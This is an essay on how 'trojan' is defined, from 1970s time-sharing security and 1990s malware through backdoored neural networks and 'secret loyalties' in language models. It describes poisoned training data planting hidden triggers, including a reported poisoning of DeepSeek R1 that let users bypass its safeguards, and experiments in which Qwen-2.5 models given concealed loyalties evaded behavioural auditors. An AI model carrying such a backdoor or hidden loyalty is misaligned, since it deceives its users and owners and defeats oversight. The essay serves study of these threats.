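# What counts as a trojan, in software and in neural networks

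## The Trojan horse in computing, and how the word reached neural networks

In computing, a trojan is a program or trained model that does something its user has not approved and does not know about, either alongside or instead of the job the user accepted it for. The full name, Trojan horse, refers to the wooden horse of Greek legend, which the Trojans hauled inside their city walls with enemy soldiers hidden in it. The term has been used in computer security since the early 1970s. Machine learning researchers later adopted it for hidden functions in neural networks, the kind of system behind present-day AI.

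The definition has four conditions. Somebody must have accepted the host, a program or model, for a legitimate job. The host must do additional work, on top of that job or in its place. The user must not have approved the additional work, and must not know about it. A chat program that also checks for updates does additional work, but the work isn't hidden if the manual mentions it. An analyst who knowingly runs a harmful program in a laboratory to study it is not deceived.

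A case from 1994 meets all four conditions. Internet Relay Chat is a system of chat rooms in which each user runs a small program, called a client, that connects to a server. In October of that year, the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which publishes warnings about security problems, announced that some copies of ircII, a popular client for Unix computers, contained a trojan. *Attitude Adjustment*, a survey Gordon and Chess wrote at IBM in the late 1990s, describes how it worked. The altered client worked normally for chatting, but if another person on the network sent it a message containing a certain keyword and a command, it ran the command on its user's computer and showed nothing on the screen. A single command could let a stranger log in to the user's account from any machine without a password. The altered copies had been available since as early as May, and at least one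 major distribution site carried them. Nobody knows how many systems they compromised.

The host in this case was ircII, a chat program that also executed strangers' commands without its users' knowledge or approval. Gordon and Chess drew on the case to define a trojan as a program that does what the user believes it will do, but also does something the user would not approve of. (Definitions differ on whether the test is what the user would approve or what somebody has in fact approved.) They contrasted ircII with the older trojans that circulated on the bulletin boards of the 1980s. One of those, CDIR.COM, was supposed to display a coloured list of the files on a disk but instead scrambled the table that the computer uses to find them. Users found out what CDIR.COM did after running it once, whereas ircII worked as a chat program, so its users had no reason to look further. The usual advice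 to get software only from legitimate sources would not have helped them. Nearly all the trojans that researchers later built into neural networks resemble ircII in that the network still does its expected task.

### Where the term comes from

The word arose from a change in how people used computers. Until the early 1960s, most machines ran one program at a time, and users came back later for the output. Time-sharing systems then let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals, with their programs and data side by side in its memory. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, date the American military's distinct concern with computer security to this change. An officer with a secret clearance might now share a machine with somebody who had none, and only the operating system, the program that controls the machine, kept their files apart. In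 February 1972 the US Air Force commissioned a panel under James P. Anderson, a computer consultant, to study the problem, and the panel finished its report that October.

An appendix to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes attacks on shared computer systems. Most exploit a mistake or a shortcut in the operating system. In scavenging, for example, a program asks for a large block of storage and reads what the previous user left there, which the system did not erase in order to save resources. In a Trojan Horse attack, which needs no such flaw or shortcut, the attacker offers the people who run the computer a program so useful that they adopt it, although they had no control over how it was made. Anderson thought a text editor would be ideal. An editor has to open its user's files, so a dishonest one can copy them for the attacker, or record the user's password,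 while editing continues as usual. The operating system has no reason to refuse, since the user is allowed to open those files. Anderson therefore attributed the weakness to lax control over which programs people put on the machine, and called the attack "the quintessence of the malicious threat" against the systems of his day.

His footnote credits D. J. Edwards with identifying the attack but doesn't say who named it. Daniel Edwards sat on the panel for the National Security Agency. MacKenzie and Pottinger credit him with the name as well as the idea, as does Bishop in *An Overview of Computer Viruses in a Research Environment*, a 1991 technical report. Edwards (2013), in *Oral history interview with Daniel J. Edwards*, discussed these attacks himself, using the name he had introduced. The name must be older than the panel's report, because Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie used it in the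 first Unix manual, dated November 1971. They cited the danger of Trojan horses as the reason for restricting changes to a file's owner, without explaining the phrase. Such attacks predate the name. Schafer, in *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, recalls that in the early 1960s Earl Boebert exploited a flaw in a Stanford University computer to alter its memory and plant what people would later call a Trojan horse.

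Historians of the term usually cite one other early Air Force document, *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974). Multics was a time-sharing system whose designers had taken more care over security than most, but the two officers broke into it with modest effort. Trojan horses come up only in passing, in a recommendation about application programs. The glossary has no entry for them, but it does have one for the trap door, which is code that an attacker plants in a system and that lies dormant until the attacker triggers it. One of their examples closely resembles the later machine-learning trojan. The attacker alters the part of the system that handles typing at a terminal, so that a special string of characters starts a hidden tool that gives whoever typed it unlimited access. Ordinary typing has no unusual effect. They added that the string has to be very unlikely, or someone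 would type it by accident.

Looking back on the exercise in *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell judged that showing how planted software could subvert a system's protections had mattered much more than any single flaw they found. One variant, a trap door hidden in a compiler, became widely known through Thompson's lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, published in 1984.

### Viruses, worms, logic bombs and back doors

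By the late 1980s newspapers were calling almost any malicious program a virus. Bishop set out to separate the terms, and most of the table below follows his usage. The trap door entry follows MacKenzie and Pottinger, who describe a trap door as a surreptitious entry point. "Back door" means the same thing.

| Term | What makes a program one | What the term is about |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan horse | It performs a stated function and secretly performs another | What the user knows |
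| Virus | It inserts copies of itself into other programs | How it spreads |
| Worm | It copies itself from computer to computer | How it spreads |
| Logic bomb | It runs when a certain event occurs, such as a date | When it runs |
| Trap door or back door | It gives somebody a concealed way into a system | Who can get in |

The terms describe different properties, so one program can fit several of them. An accounting package that secretly erases its records on a Friday the 13th is a trojan and contains a logic bomb. A trojan does not have to spread itself, because its users carry it, but some have copied themselves. Bishop describes a version of a computer game called *animal* that made a second copy of itself whenever anyone played it, and that reached other sites on the tapes of users who moved. He classes it as a replicating Trojan horse. It copied itself whole without altering other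 programs, so it was not a virus.

When Bishop wrote, writers disagreed about whether every virus is a trojan. A virus infects other programs and may then perform some further action. Some writers regarded the infection as covert and so considered a virus a kind of trojan. Others regarded the infection as the virus's overt function, so that only a virus with a secret second action carries a trojan inside it. The four conditions support the first view, at least for the infected program, which somebody accepted for a job and which now copies code into other files without the user's approval or knowledge. The conditions also exclude some famous cases, such as the program that made several thousand computers unusable in November 1988. It entered them over the Internet by itself. No user had accepted it for any job, so it had no host in the sense that a trojan requires.

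Security specialists had good reason to distinguish trojans from back doors, since each can exist without the other. Anderson described the Trojan Horse as a way of getting code with trap doors into a system. Gordon and Chess treat a back door as one of several possible payloads, and among the most dangerous, because the attacker does not have to decide in advance what damage to do. The trojan CDIR.COM gave nobody access to the machine. An intruder who breaks into a computer and leaves a concealed login for the next visit has made a back door without deceiving anyone about a program's purpose. Back Orifice, which a group called the Cult of the Dead Cow released in the late 1990s, was a back door for Windows that gave a remote attacker full control of the machine. It came with separate tools for packing it into copies of legitimate programs, and those copies were the trojans.

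### Neural networks, weights and training

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. In face recognition the input might be the brightness of each point in a photograph, and the output one score for each person on file, with the highest score taken as the answer. The calculation runs through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a fixed formula, the activation function. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, illustrate this with a miniature network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two neurons in the middle and one at the end. In slightly simplified notation:

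h₁ = φ(w₁₁x₁ + w₂₁x₂)

h₂ = φ(w₁₂x₁ + w₂₂x₂)

output = φ(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂)

Here φ is the activation function, h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the middle neurons, and the four w's and two v's are the weights. Once the designer has chosen the layout and φ, the six weights alone determine what the network computes. Networks in practical use are broadly similar but have millions or billions of weights.

Nobody writes the weights by hand; a procedure called training finds them. The trainer assembles a training set, a collection of inputs that each come with the right answer, and begins with more or less arbitrary weights. A formula then measures how wrong the network is over the whole set. A common choice is

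E = (1/2n) Σ ‖f(w, xᵢ) − yᵢ‖²

where n is the number of examples, f(w, xᵢ) is the network's output for example i with the current weights w, and yᵢ is the right answer. For each weight, the training program works out how E would change if that weight rose a little. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces E most steeply, and repeats this until they settle. The finished network does whatever the examples rewarded. If somebody has slipped in examples that pair a spy's photograph with an employee's name, training will fit those as readily as the rest, and the result is a list of decimals in which no line is marked as the spy's.

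To find out how well training has worked, the trainer or buyer runs the network on a test set, which consists of examples with known answers that were not used in training. The network's accuracy is the share of these examples it gets right. An accuracy of 98% is good evidence of how the network handles inputs that resemble the test set, but weak evidence of how it handles other inputs.

### From programs to weights

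Geigel (2013), an engineer at the Polytechnic University of Puerto Rico, took the idea fairly literally. To build his neural network Trojan, he trained a network on a compromised dataset and surrounded it with modified code. The training stored a malicious payload in the ordinary sense, a piece of software, in the weights alongside what the network needed for its intended task. A specific input triggered the interpretation of the data as payload. Geigel built one version on a basic network and another on a network with connections for processing sequences, and tested them with synthetic payloads and an existing binary program.

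His design meets the four conditions, but it uses the network mostly as a hiding place for a conventional program. That program does the harm, and could have done the same harm from anywhere else on the disk. The scheme also needs altered code around the network to turn the stored numbers back into instructions, so an inspector could find evidence of it by reading that code alone. Later research built on the idea of making the hidden function part of what the network itself computes, such as a wrong classification, so that the surrounding software can be free of malicious code.

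Liu and colleagues, at the University of Maryland, took that step. Training a large network was slow (a few weeks, in their example, for a leading image-recognition network on a state-of-the-art processor), so more and more people were using networks that others had trained. Liu and colleagues borrowed their vocabulary from the chip industry, where one company buys ready-made design blocks, known as intellectual property or IP, from another. A vendor who trains a network for sale can also train it to perform hidden malicious functions, which they called "neural Trojans". Their definition is narrower than the four conditions, because the function must be malicious and the vendor must have built it in.

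Their example is an access-control system whose designer buys a network to recognise the faces of people who may enter. The vendor has trained it to recognise those people correctly, but also to identify a certain spy as one of them. The designer tests it on photographs of the authorised staff, the only relevant photographs available, and it passes, so the system later admits the spy. Liu and colleagues describe this using two distributions, or populations from which inputs might come. The buyer knows the legitimate distribution and tests on samples of it. The vendor picks the trigger from a different one, partly so that tests will miss it and partly because a trigger that resembled legitimate inputs would reduce the network's accuracy on them.

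Their idea came from watermarking, a benign practice in which earlier researchers had trained networks to give prearranged answers to a secret set of inputs so that the maker could later prove authorship. Such a watermark is technically much the same as a neural trojan, but its extra answers serve a different purpose.

The faces were only an illustration. For the experiment they used images of handwritten digits as legitimate inputs and printed figure 4s as triggers. The trojan took effect in more than 99% of the cases in which the network received a trigger, while accuracy on legitimate digits stood at 98%. By the standards of today's models this was a toy problem. It established that a small network has room for both jobs and that ordinary accuracy need not suffer noticeably. They also tried three defences:

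- A filter for unusual inputs caught 99.8% of the triggers, but it rejected 12.2% of legitimate inputs as well.
- Further training of the purchased network brought the trojan's success rate below 6% and accuracy down to 96%.
- A second network, which redrew each image in the style of legitimate ones before the purchased network received it, left 9.8% of the triggers effective.

Printed digits look quite unlike handwriting, which presumably made the filter's work easier than it would be against a subtler trigger.

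Liu and colleagues distinguished the trojan from two familiar attacks. In what they called a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data to make the network worse at everything, and the victim can see the damage in any test. (Data poisoning in the wider sense, changing the training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wishes, is one way to plant a trojan.) In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves the network unchanged and looks for inputs that a clean network gets wrong because of a weakness nobody planted. For example, one network classified a photograph of a panda with great confidence as a gibbon after alterations too slight for a person to notice.

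### The comparison with hardware trojans

The closest relative Liu and colleagues found for the neural trojan was the hardware trojan, a malicious change to a circuit that makes it malfunction under certain conditions. A chip with a trojan works correctly for the vast majority of inputs, so simple testing is unlikely to expose it, but when a rare condition occurs, it behaves very differently from how it should. The same is true of the network with the spy's face. Liu and colleagues also named two ways in which the network is the harder case.

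People expect a neural network to make mistakes. A circuit for adding numbers has an exact specification, so a single wrong sum shows that something is amiss. A face recogniser that is right 98 times in 100 is still performing as expected when it mistakes a stranger for an employee. A user who happens upon the trigger will therefore see what looks like an ordinary error. The software equivalent would be if ircII had been known to execute a random command now and then.

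The other is the lack of a trusted copy. Chip engineers can compare a suspect chip with a "golden chip", one known to be free of tampering. Software has rough equivalents. Gordon and Chess point out that anyone who read the source code of the altered ircII would have found the addition, and Karger and Schell noted that a bit-by-bit comparison with the compiler's listing exposes a trap door in machine code. The buyer of a network bought it because they lacked the means to make one, so they have nothing to compare it with and can only test its behaviour. Even if they could afford to train a second network on the same clean data, a difference in weights would not be evidence of tampering, because training usually starts from random weights and the two networks would differ throughout anyway.

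### How "trojan" and "backdoor" became synonyms

In their face-recognition example, Liu and colleagues wrote that the vendor adds a "back door". A few lines later they defined the neural Trojan, and they gave no sign that the two terms meant different things. Using the terms interchangeably became normal. The documentation of TrojAI, a research toolkit for building and studying such models, lists backdoor attack and trapdoor attack as other names for a Trojan attack. All three mean altering a model so that it responds incorrectly to a specific trigger, which should be rare in normal use, and behaves correctly otherwise. In one of the documentation's examples, an image classifier mistakes a stop sign with a sticky note on it for a speed-limit sign.

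Using "trojan" and "backdoor" interchangeably makes some sense for neural networks. An image classifier has no accounts to log in to and no files to open. People can only give it inputs and receive outputs. A concealed way in can therefore only be an input that triggers a secret response, and that response is also the network's concealed work. Either name also fits the history of the terms. What machine-learning researchers call a trojan behaves like the trap door in the 1970s reports that responds to a special string of characters, and it reaches its victim as a useful gift, as in Anderson's description.

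In machine learning, the word "trojan" now almost always implies a trigger, but in software it never did. CDIR.COM, for example, did its damage every time anyone ran it. The old distinction between a Trojan horse and a trap door becomes useful again once a model can do more than classify. A language model that reads its user's files and executes commands could have a hidden function that sends those files elsewhere without letting anyone in. A security specialist of 1972 would have called that a Trojan horse without a trap door.

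## Unapproved work: whose approval counts

If the company that trained this language model had itself arranged the file copying, the company would approve of the extra work and the users would not, so whether the model is a trojan would depend on whose approval counts. Definitions of software trojans seldom settle this, partly because they disagree about what makes work unapproved. Some writers compare the program with its specification, some ask whether it harms security, and others ask whether its user would object.

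### Departure from a specification

Desmedt (2011), in the encyclopedia entry *Trojan Horses, Computer Viruses, and Worms*, defines a Trojan horse solely by reference to a program's specification, a formal or informal statement of what the program should do. Under this definition, a program that differs from the specified one contains a Trojan horse, which may or may not be malicious. The antivirus company Sophos printed nearly the same definition in a 1999 reference guide. Whalley (1999) includes the Sophos definition among six collected in *Testing Times for Trojans*, a paper on testing whether antivirus products detect trojans.

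This standard is appealing because anyone who has both the specification and the program can compare them without considering what anyone wanted. Digital signatures, one of the protections Desmedt recommends, similarly let a user check that a program is still the one its developer signed. But a spreadsheet that rounds a figure wrongly also differs from its specification, so on a literal reading every program with a bug contains a trojan. More seriously, the standard can miss trojans. If a company's internal specification for a text editor includes sending a copy of every document to head office, the editor meets its specification even though customers would be surprised by what it does.

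Brunnstein, a computer scientist at the University of Hamburg, tried to revise the standard in *From AntiVirus to AntiMalware Software and Beyond* (1999). He described trojans as features that are both "unwished and unspecified", so a feature missing from the specification must also be unwanted to count. He also distinguished "normal" dysfunctions, which come from poor software engineering, from intentionally malevolent ones. Under his account, the spreadsheet is no longer a trojan.

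Brunnstein also widened what counts as the specification. As Gordon and Chess quote him, it consists of all the specifications, "formal or informal", from which one can conclude what the proper work of the program is and rule out certain undesired functions. A manual could count, and so perhaps could an advertisement or a file name. He looked beyond formal documents because he thought users were becoming more dependent on complex systems and less able to tell whether a system was doing what they needed, since much of what it did had no visible effect. But people can interpret an informal specification differently, and some never see it.

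### Harm to security

The US Department of Defense defined trojans differently in the Orange Book, its 1985 criteria for evaluating computer systems. Gordon and Chess quote the definition, in which a trojan has a useful or apparently useful function, plus hidden functions that misuse the permissions of whoever runs it "to the detriment of security". The example is a program that secretly copies a sensitive file for the program's author, which is essentially what Anderson's dishonest text editor does.

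This definition works well on a military computer, because the organisation has written rules about who may see which information. An inspector can check whether the hidden function breaks those rules without finding out what the user thinks. The organisation's approval counts, not the user's, and the user may be the person the rules restrain. An officer might be delighted with a tool that passes secret files to a colleague who lacks clearance, but the tool still harms security. Although this is a software definition, it comes close to the owner's point of view that machine-learning researchers later adopted.

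Its weakness is that people object to many things that are not breaches of security. For example, a price-comparison program might secretly put its maker's products at the top. It would read no file it should not read and give no intruder access, but its users would feel cheated if they found out. Later definitions have loosened the condition. In its glossary entry for *trojan horse*, NIST, the US standards agency, now refers to a "hidden and potentially malicious function" that evades security mechanisms, and says that misuse of permissions happens only sometimes. Young's handbook chapter, *Trojan Horse Programs*, does not require harm at all. He defines a trojan as code inside a program that performs some function the user does not expect, and says that the mildest trojans are only a nuisance.

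### What the user would not approve of

Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns (1999) wrote that viruses and trojans make computers do things their users don't want, which is the third standard in everyday terms. Gordon and Chess reached a more exact version by revising their definition whenever a case didn't fit. They started with the definition in the Dirty Dozen, a list of harmful programs that circulated on bulletin boards from 1985. The list defined a trojan as a program that purposely damages the user's system when it runs, which fit CDIR.COM.

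An Internet Relay Chat script called IRCop led Gordon and Chess to change their definition of a trojan. It supposedly made its user a channel operator, who has authority over a chat room. Instead, it deleted the user's files while sending insults and jokes to the chat room under the user's name, then tried to mail the computer's protected password file to somebody else. None of this was hidden in the script, which was readable text with comments that made each step clear. They concluded that it was a trojan for those who received it because a malicious user had told them it did something else. After considering ircII, which did its expected job as well, they settled on the definition based on what the user would not approve of.

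Whalley rewrote their definition. In his version, the user believes a program will do one thing, which he called its perceived purpose. Whether or not the program does that, it also does something else, the payload, which the perceived purpose does not require and the user would not approve of. The necessity condition excludes ordinary side effects. For example, someone compressing a large folder may dislike how long the computer stays busy, but compression requires that time.

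Whalley was thinking particularly of subscribers to America Online (AOL), then a very large internet service. An attacker would pose as an AOL technician and send a subscriber a program, claiming, for example, that it would speed up access by 400%. When the subscriber ran it, it sent their account details to the attacker. The program did not have to speed anything up and did not destroy anything, so definitions that require a working host would miss it, as would those that require damage. Whalley also left out intent, so his definition covers some bugs.

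Disapproval is a better standard than surprise, as the program GHOST illustrates. Brian Myers, a programmer at Access Softek, gave it away. It drew ghosts on the screen, with some extra pictures on any Friday the 13th. In 1996 a rumour spread that it would attack computer networks on that date. Norton AntiVirus flagged it by accident, and McAfee, another antivirus company, examined it, declared it a trojan and added "GhostFriday.Trojan" to the programs its scanner looked for. McAfee later withdrew the label. GHOST is a trojan by Young's definition, because users did not expect the extra pictures. Gordon and Chess consider the label a mistake, and GHOST is not a trojan by their definition, because hardly anyone who wanted ghosts on the screen would object to a few extra pictures.

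Gordon asks what the user *would* approve of, not what the user *has* approved, and so do Chess and Whalley. A program that silently repairs a security hole in itself does work that nobody approved, but few people would mind. Page 30 of another program's licence might allow it to sell the user's address book, and everyone who clicked "I agree" has formally approved the sale. Asking what users would approve of gives a more sensible answer in both cases than asking what they have approved, but somebody has to guess what they would approve of.

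Whalley accepted that his definition was subjective, but he thought every definition of a trojan had to be, and that his made the subjectivity explicit. The malicious program Happy99 arrived by email with no message, so the only clue to its purpose was the file name, HAPPY99.EXE. Where a manual exists, the perceived purpose depends on whether the user reads it, and perhaps on whether it was translated correctly. The International Computer Security Association, a testing organisation, was then planning to have a panel of experts vote on suspicious programs. Whalley suggested trying the panel on two tools with bad reputations, NetBus 2 and Back Orifice 2000, and on Microsoft's Systems Management Server, a respectable product for administering computers remotely. He wanted to know whether the votes would change if the experts knew of the controversy over these programs.

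### One program under several names

Gordon and Chess give an example in which the code stays the same. A utility called qformat.com wipes the disk in drive A by formatting it, without asking for confirmation. They imagine five things that could happen to the file and ask when it becomes a trojan. The table applies Whalley's definition to each case.

| What happens to the file | What the person who runs it probably expects | Is it a trojan for that person? |
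|---|---|---|
| It keeps the name qformat.com | A quick format | No |
| (a) Someone renames it myform.com | A format, if they take the hint | Probably not |
| (b) Someone renames it zz.com | Nothing in particular | Doubtful, since it has no perceived purpose |
| (c) Someone renames it sexy.exe | Pictures, unless they renamed it themselves | Only if they don't know what it is |
| (d) Someone copies it to another machine as sexy.exe | Pictures | Very likely |
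| (e) Someone packages it as a new version of a popular compression utility | Compressed files | Yes |

To Gordon and Chess, the original is clearly not a trojan and the repackaged version clearly is. They had real examples of repackaging, such as a fake 1995 release of PKZIP, a popular compression program, that tried to erase the user's hard drive. They leave the other cases, (b) to (d), open because the answer depends on what the operator of the computer knows.

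The program never becomes a trojan for the person who renames it, because that person knows what it does. It becomes one when it reaches somebody who expects something other than formatting and would mind losing the contents of the disk. That can happen at (c) if two people share the machine. It is much more likely at (d), because the file has been moved without any explanation of what it does. At (e) the packaging gives everyone the same false expectation, though an expert who recognised the file could still use it to format disks and would not be deceived.

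Neither of the other standards gives these answers on its own. The designer's specification for qformat.com calls for a format without a prompt, and the program meets it at every step, including (e). Getting (e) right requires judging the program by the specification of the compression utility it is presented as. Brunnstein's informal specifications allow this, but only by including the name and packaging, which shape the user's expectations. The designer's specification and the user's expectations then differ only in unusual cases, such as when a user misreads an accurate manual. Harm to security doesn't distinguish the cases either, because the disk is equally blank in every row of the table. Only the word "hidden" in the Orange Book's definition separates (e) from the original, and whether a function is hidden depends on what the user knows.

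Antivirus companies found this awkward. A tester can prove that a sample is a virus by running it and watching it copy itself. Whalley pointed out that no such test exists for a trojan, and that a file's bytes are no longer enough to decide whether a scanner should flag it.

### What a neural network should do

A neural network's weights alone don't show whether it is a trojan, just as a program's bytes alone don't. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an access-control network recognises a certain spy as a member of staff. If the man really did work in the building, recognising him would be correct, with the same weights. To call the network a trojan, an inspector needs to know what it should do, and there are several places to look.

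One is the task, which a buyer might state in a sentence, such as "identify the people who may enter". Admitting the spy plainly violates that statement, but so does every ordinary mistake. Since practically every network makes mistakes, Desmedt's definition would then count practically every network as a trojan, even before anyone had tampered with it.

Another is the labelled data in the training set, which are exact but cover very little. A common collection of handwritten digits has 70,000 labelled images, each 28 points wide and 28 high. Even if every point could only be black or white, the number of possible images would be

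2^(28×28) = 2^784 ≈ 10^236

The data specify the answer for 70,000 of these images. Most of the rest look like static, and nobody has a view on what the network should answer for them. Others clearly have a right answer, including Liu and colleagues' triggers, which were printed 4s. A person asked to read digits would say 4, but someone who consulted only the handwritten examples would find no printed digits.

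Training data are also a flawed specification because an attacker can write part of them. If planted examples teach a network to accept the spy, the network has a trojan, but it also does what the training data specify. An inspector who treats the data as the specification would have to conclude that the network has no trojan. The inspector can say that the spy's photograph does not belong in the data only by appealing to what the owner wanted from them.

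Companies that make language models now publish documents that look more like traditional specifications. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a "formal framework for model behavior". In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Infobae's Spanish-language news report *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within whatever room remains.

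To be faithful to intent, rather than literally obedient, the model should understand what OpenAI, the developers and the users want and value, and use judgement where its understanding is incomplete. In one of the document's examples, a user asks for help comparing job offers. The model may assume that predictable hours matter to this user, who has mentioned them before, as long as it states the assumption and lets the user correct it. Many different replies would meet this condition, which doesn't determine which offer should rank highest.

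This openness is deliberate, since nobody could list the right reply to every message people might send, but it makes the document a poor tool for finding trojans. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), observes that the five values often conflict, so the document is necessarily about trade-offs. He complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help in hard cases. Some principles are only defaults that users can explicitly override, so the specification may differ from one user's conversation to another's. Mowshowitz also contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in the constitution that Anthropic, a rival company, wrote for its model Claude. An inspector would find it even harder to check a single reply against a description of good character.

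Even a clear departure from such a document does little to show that a model is a trojan. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not fully reflect the updated Model Spec. If every model departs from its specification somewhere, a departure does not make a model a trojan.

The Model Spec is more useful where it contains a firm commitment. A model that conceals whom it works for violates honesty and transparency, whatever else is left to judgement. Elsewhere, what the model should do depends on people's wishes. Mowshowitz describes a passage that requires the model to check with a person who might not, on reflection, endorse their own request. That is very close to asking what the user would approve of, so the Model Spec contains the user-based standard. But it also requires the model to heed the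 wishes of developers and OpenAI, which can differ from the user's.

The standard of harm to security is easier to apply to networks, but the result depends on the system that uses the network's output. A face recogniser only produces a name, and the harm arises because a lock acts on that name. The same hidden behaviour in a program that sorts holiday photographs would not threaten anyone's security, though the program's owner might still object to it.

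### Owners and users

For most of the programs that Gordon and Chess discussed, it hardly mattered whether a definition referred to the user or the owner, because the person who downloaded a chat client, for example, also ran it and bore the consequences. A language model may involve more parties. One company trains it, a bank puts it on its website, and a customer types questions into it. Software definitions would normally treat the customer as the user. Machine-learning researchers more often take the point of view of the model owner, the person or organisation that commissions, trains or deploys the model and is responsible for it. In Liu and colleagues' example, the deceived party is the system designer who bought the network. The staff who walk through the door are also the network's users in a sense, but the definition does not mention them.

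The next table sets four situations against the standards described so far, with the owner's approval in a column of its own.

| Situation | Does it depart from the specification? | Does it harm security? | Would users disapprove? | Is it unapproved by the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider deceives the owner | Yes | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| An employee deceives the owner | Yes | Usually | Usually | Yes |
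| The owner deceives the users | Yes, if the published one counts | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| The owner hides a watermark | Yes, if the specification omits it | Rarely | Rarely | No |

The answers in the last two columns conflict only if a model must be a trojan for everybody or for nobody. The qformat example suggests that we can instead say for whom the model is a trojan, just as the file called sexy.exe was one for the second user but not for the first.

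Unapproved work by outsiders is the least controversial case, but even here the owner and some users can disagree. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code collections. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1 on them, and the text left a weakness that let users get past the model's safety restrictions. DeepSeek had not approved this, but a user who knew the trick and wanted the restrictions gone would have welcomed it. The model was a trojan to DeepSeek, while to that user it simply had a convenient backdoor. A definition that refers only to the user is hard to apply here, because the function harms the company and third parties by giving some users what they want.

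When an employee tampers with a model, it can be hard to say who the owner is. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists insiders at AI companies among the likely attackers. If the insider is a junior engineer, the company has plainly not approved. But *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a 2026 essay, gives more weight to senior executives and technical leads, who have direct access to the company's training systems. If a chief executive orders a hidden function without telling the board, whether the company has approved it depends on what the chief executive may decide alone. If the board had known and agreed, the same function would be the company's own deception of its users.

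### Secret loyalties

Much recent research on this kind of deception uses the term "secret loyalty". According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026), a model has a secret loyalty if somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and operators, auditors, users or others it affects do not learn of this during regular operations. The agenda calls this actor the principal, which might be a state, a corporation or an executive of the company that made the model.

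Secret loyalties differ in when they operate and what they lead the model to do. A model with a narrow loyalty might insert a particular flaw into a program whenever a certain password appears, much like the trojans with triggers from the previous decade. A model with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities in every conversation and choose how best to serve the principal. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and ability to scheme for an attacker in that way, but may soon gain them.

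The agenda describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger have already given narrow loyalties to versions of Qwen-2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download. The altered models took actions that favoured the principal under specific conditions. Auditors with a realistic degree of access who could study only the models' behaviour failed to tell the altered models from unaltered ones. Asking a model outright never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form.

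The agenda's closest example from a publicly available product is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 people found that it consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of where it came from. If xAI is right, the behaviour was not a secret loyalty under the agenda's definition, because nobody caused it on purpose. A user who wanted an independent answer had the same reason to object whether or not it was intended, so the user-based definitions, which don't mention intent, fit the case better.

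Whether a model counts as a trojan for its users depends largely on disclosure. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), a conference paper on the same research, distinguishes secret loyalties from overt ones, such as instructions that a company documents in its model specification. Public scrutiny and market pressure may be able to deal with an overt loyalty. If a company announces that its assistant will recommend the company's own products, customers can allow for that or go elsewhere. They may dislike the behaviour, but the model would be a trojan for them only if the company had not told them about it.

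A definition based only on the owner's approval misses this kind of deception. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* considers models that work for the US government. Federal agencies have good reason to look for behaviour that favours the developer or a function planted by a foreign power, but the executive branch has no such reason to look for hidden objectives that favour itself. If the owner decides what counts as unapproved, the owner's own hidden functions will always count as approved. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) proposes, among other remedies, greater transparency and spreading decision-making authority among several parties, which would give people other than the owner a chance to object.

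Banerjee and Aarne's definition nearly covers both sides. They define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise an AI system's behaviour. Because of the "or", a modification that the owner has authorised but kept secret still counts. The definition works less well where the owner is the deceiver, for two reasons. A loyalty that the company trained into the model from the start is arguably not a modification. And the main attackers they name are nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations, which leaves out the company acting as a whole.

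### Watermarks

A watermark is a set of secret inputs with prearranged answers that an owner hides in a network for a legitimate purpose, to mark it as theirs. An inspector who found the inputs by experiment could not tell from the weights whether they were an attacker's backdoor or the owner's watermark.

The definitions disagree about the watermark much as they did about GHOST. Desmedt's makes it a trojan if the specification omits it, since he does not require malice. Liu and colleagues' excludes it because they require the hidden function to be malicious. By the owner's standard, it is an approved function that the maker has good reason to hide, since a thief who knew the secret inputs could try to retrain the network to answer them differently. Most users would presumably not mind, as they will never send one of those inputs. The only person certain to object is someone who means to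 steal the network. The user-based definitions do not exclude that objection, so they need to require that objections be reasonable.

Whether the mark harms security depends on the prearranged answers. Suppose a face-recognition network controls a door, and its maker chooses an abstract pattern as a secret input and a real employee's name as the answer. Anyone who learns the pattern can then open the door by holding it up to the camera. The maker meant only to mark the network, but has created the same weakness as the vendor who planted the spy's face. If the answer matched no one on the staff list, the pattern would still prove authorship but wouldn't open the door.

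The maker approved the watermark, but after a sale the buyer runs the network and is responsible for it. If the maker disclosed the watermark in the contract, the buyer has approved it, even without knowing the secret inputs. Otherwise, the buyer has a network with a function they neither know about nor have approved, even though its weights have not changed.

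## Normal behaviour, trigger and payload: the formal definition

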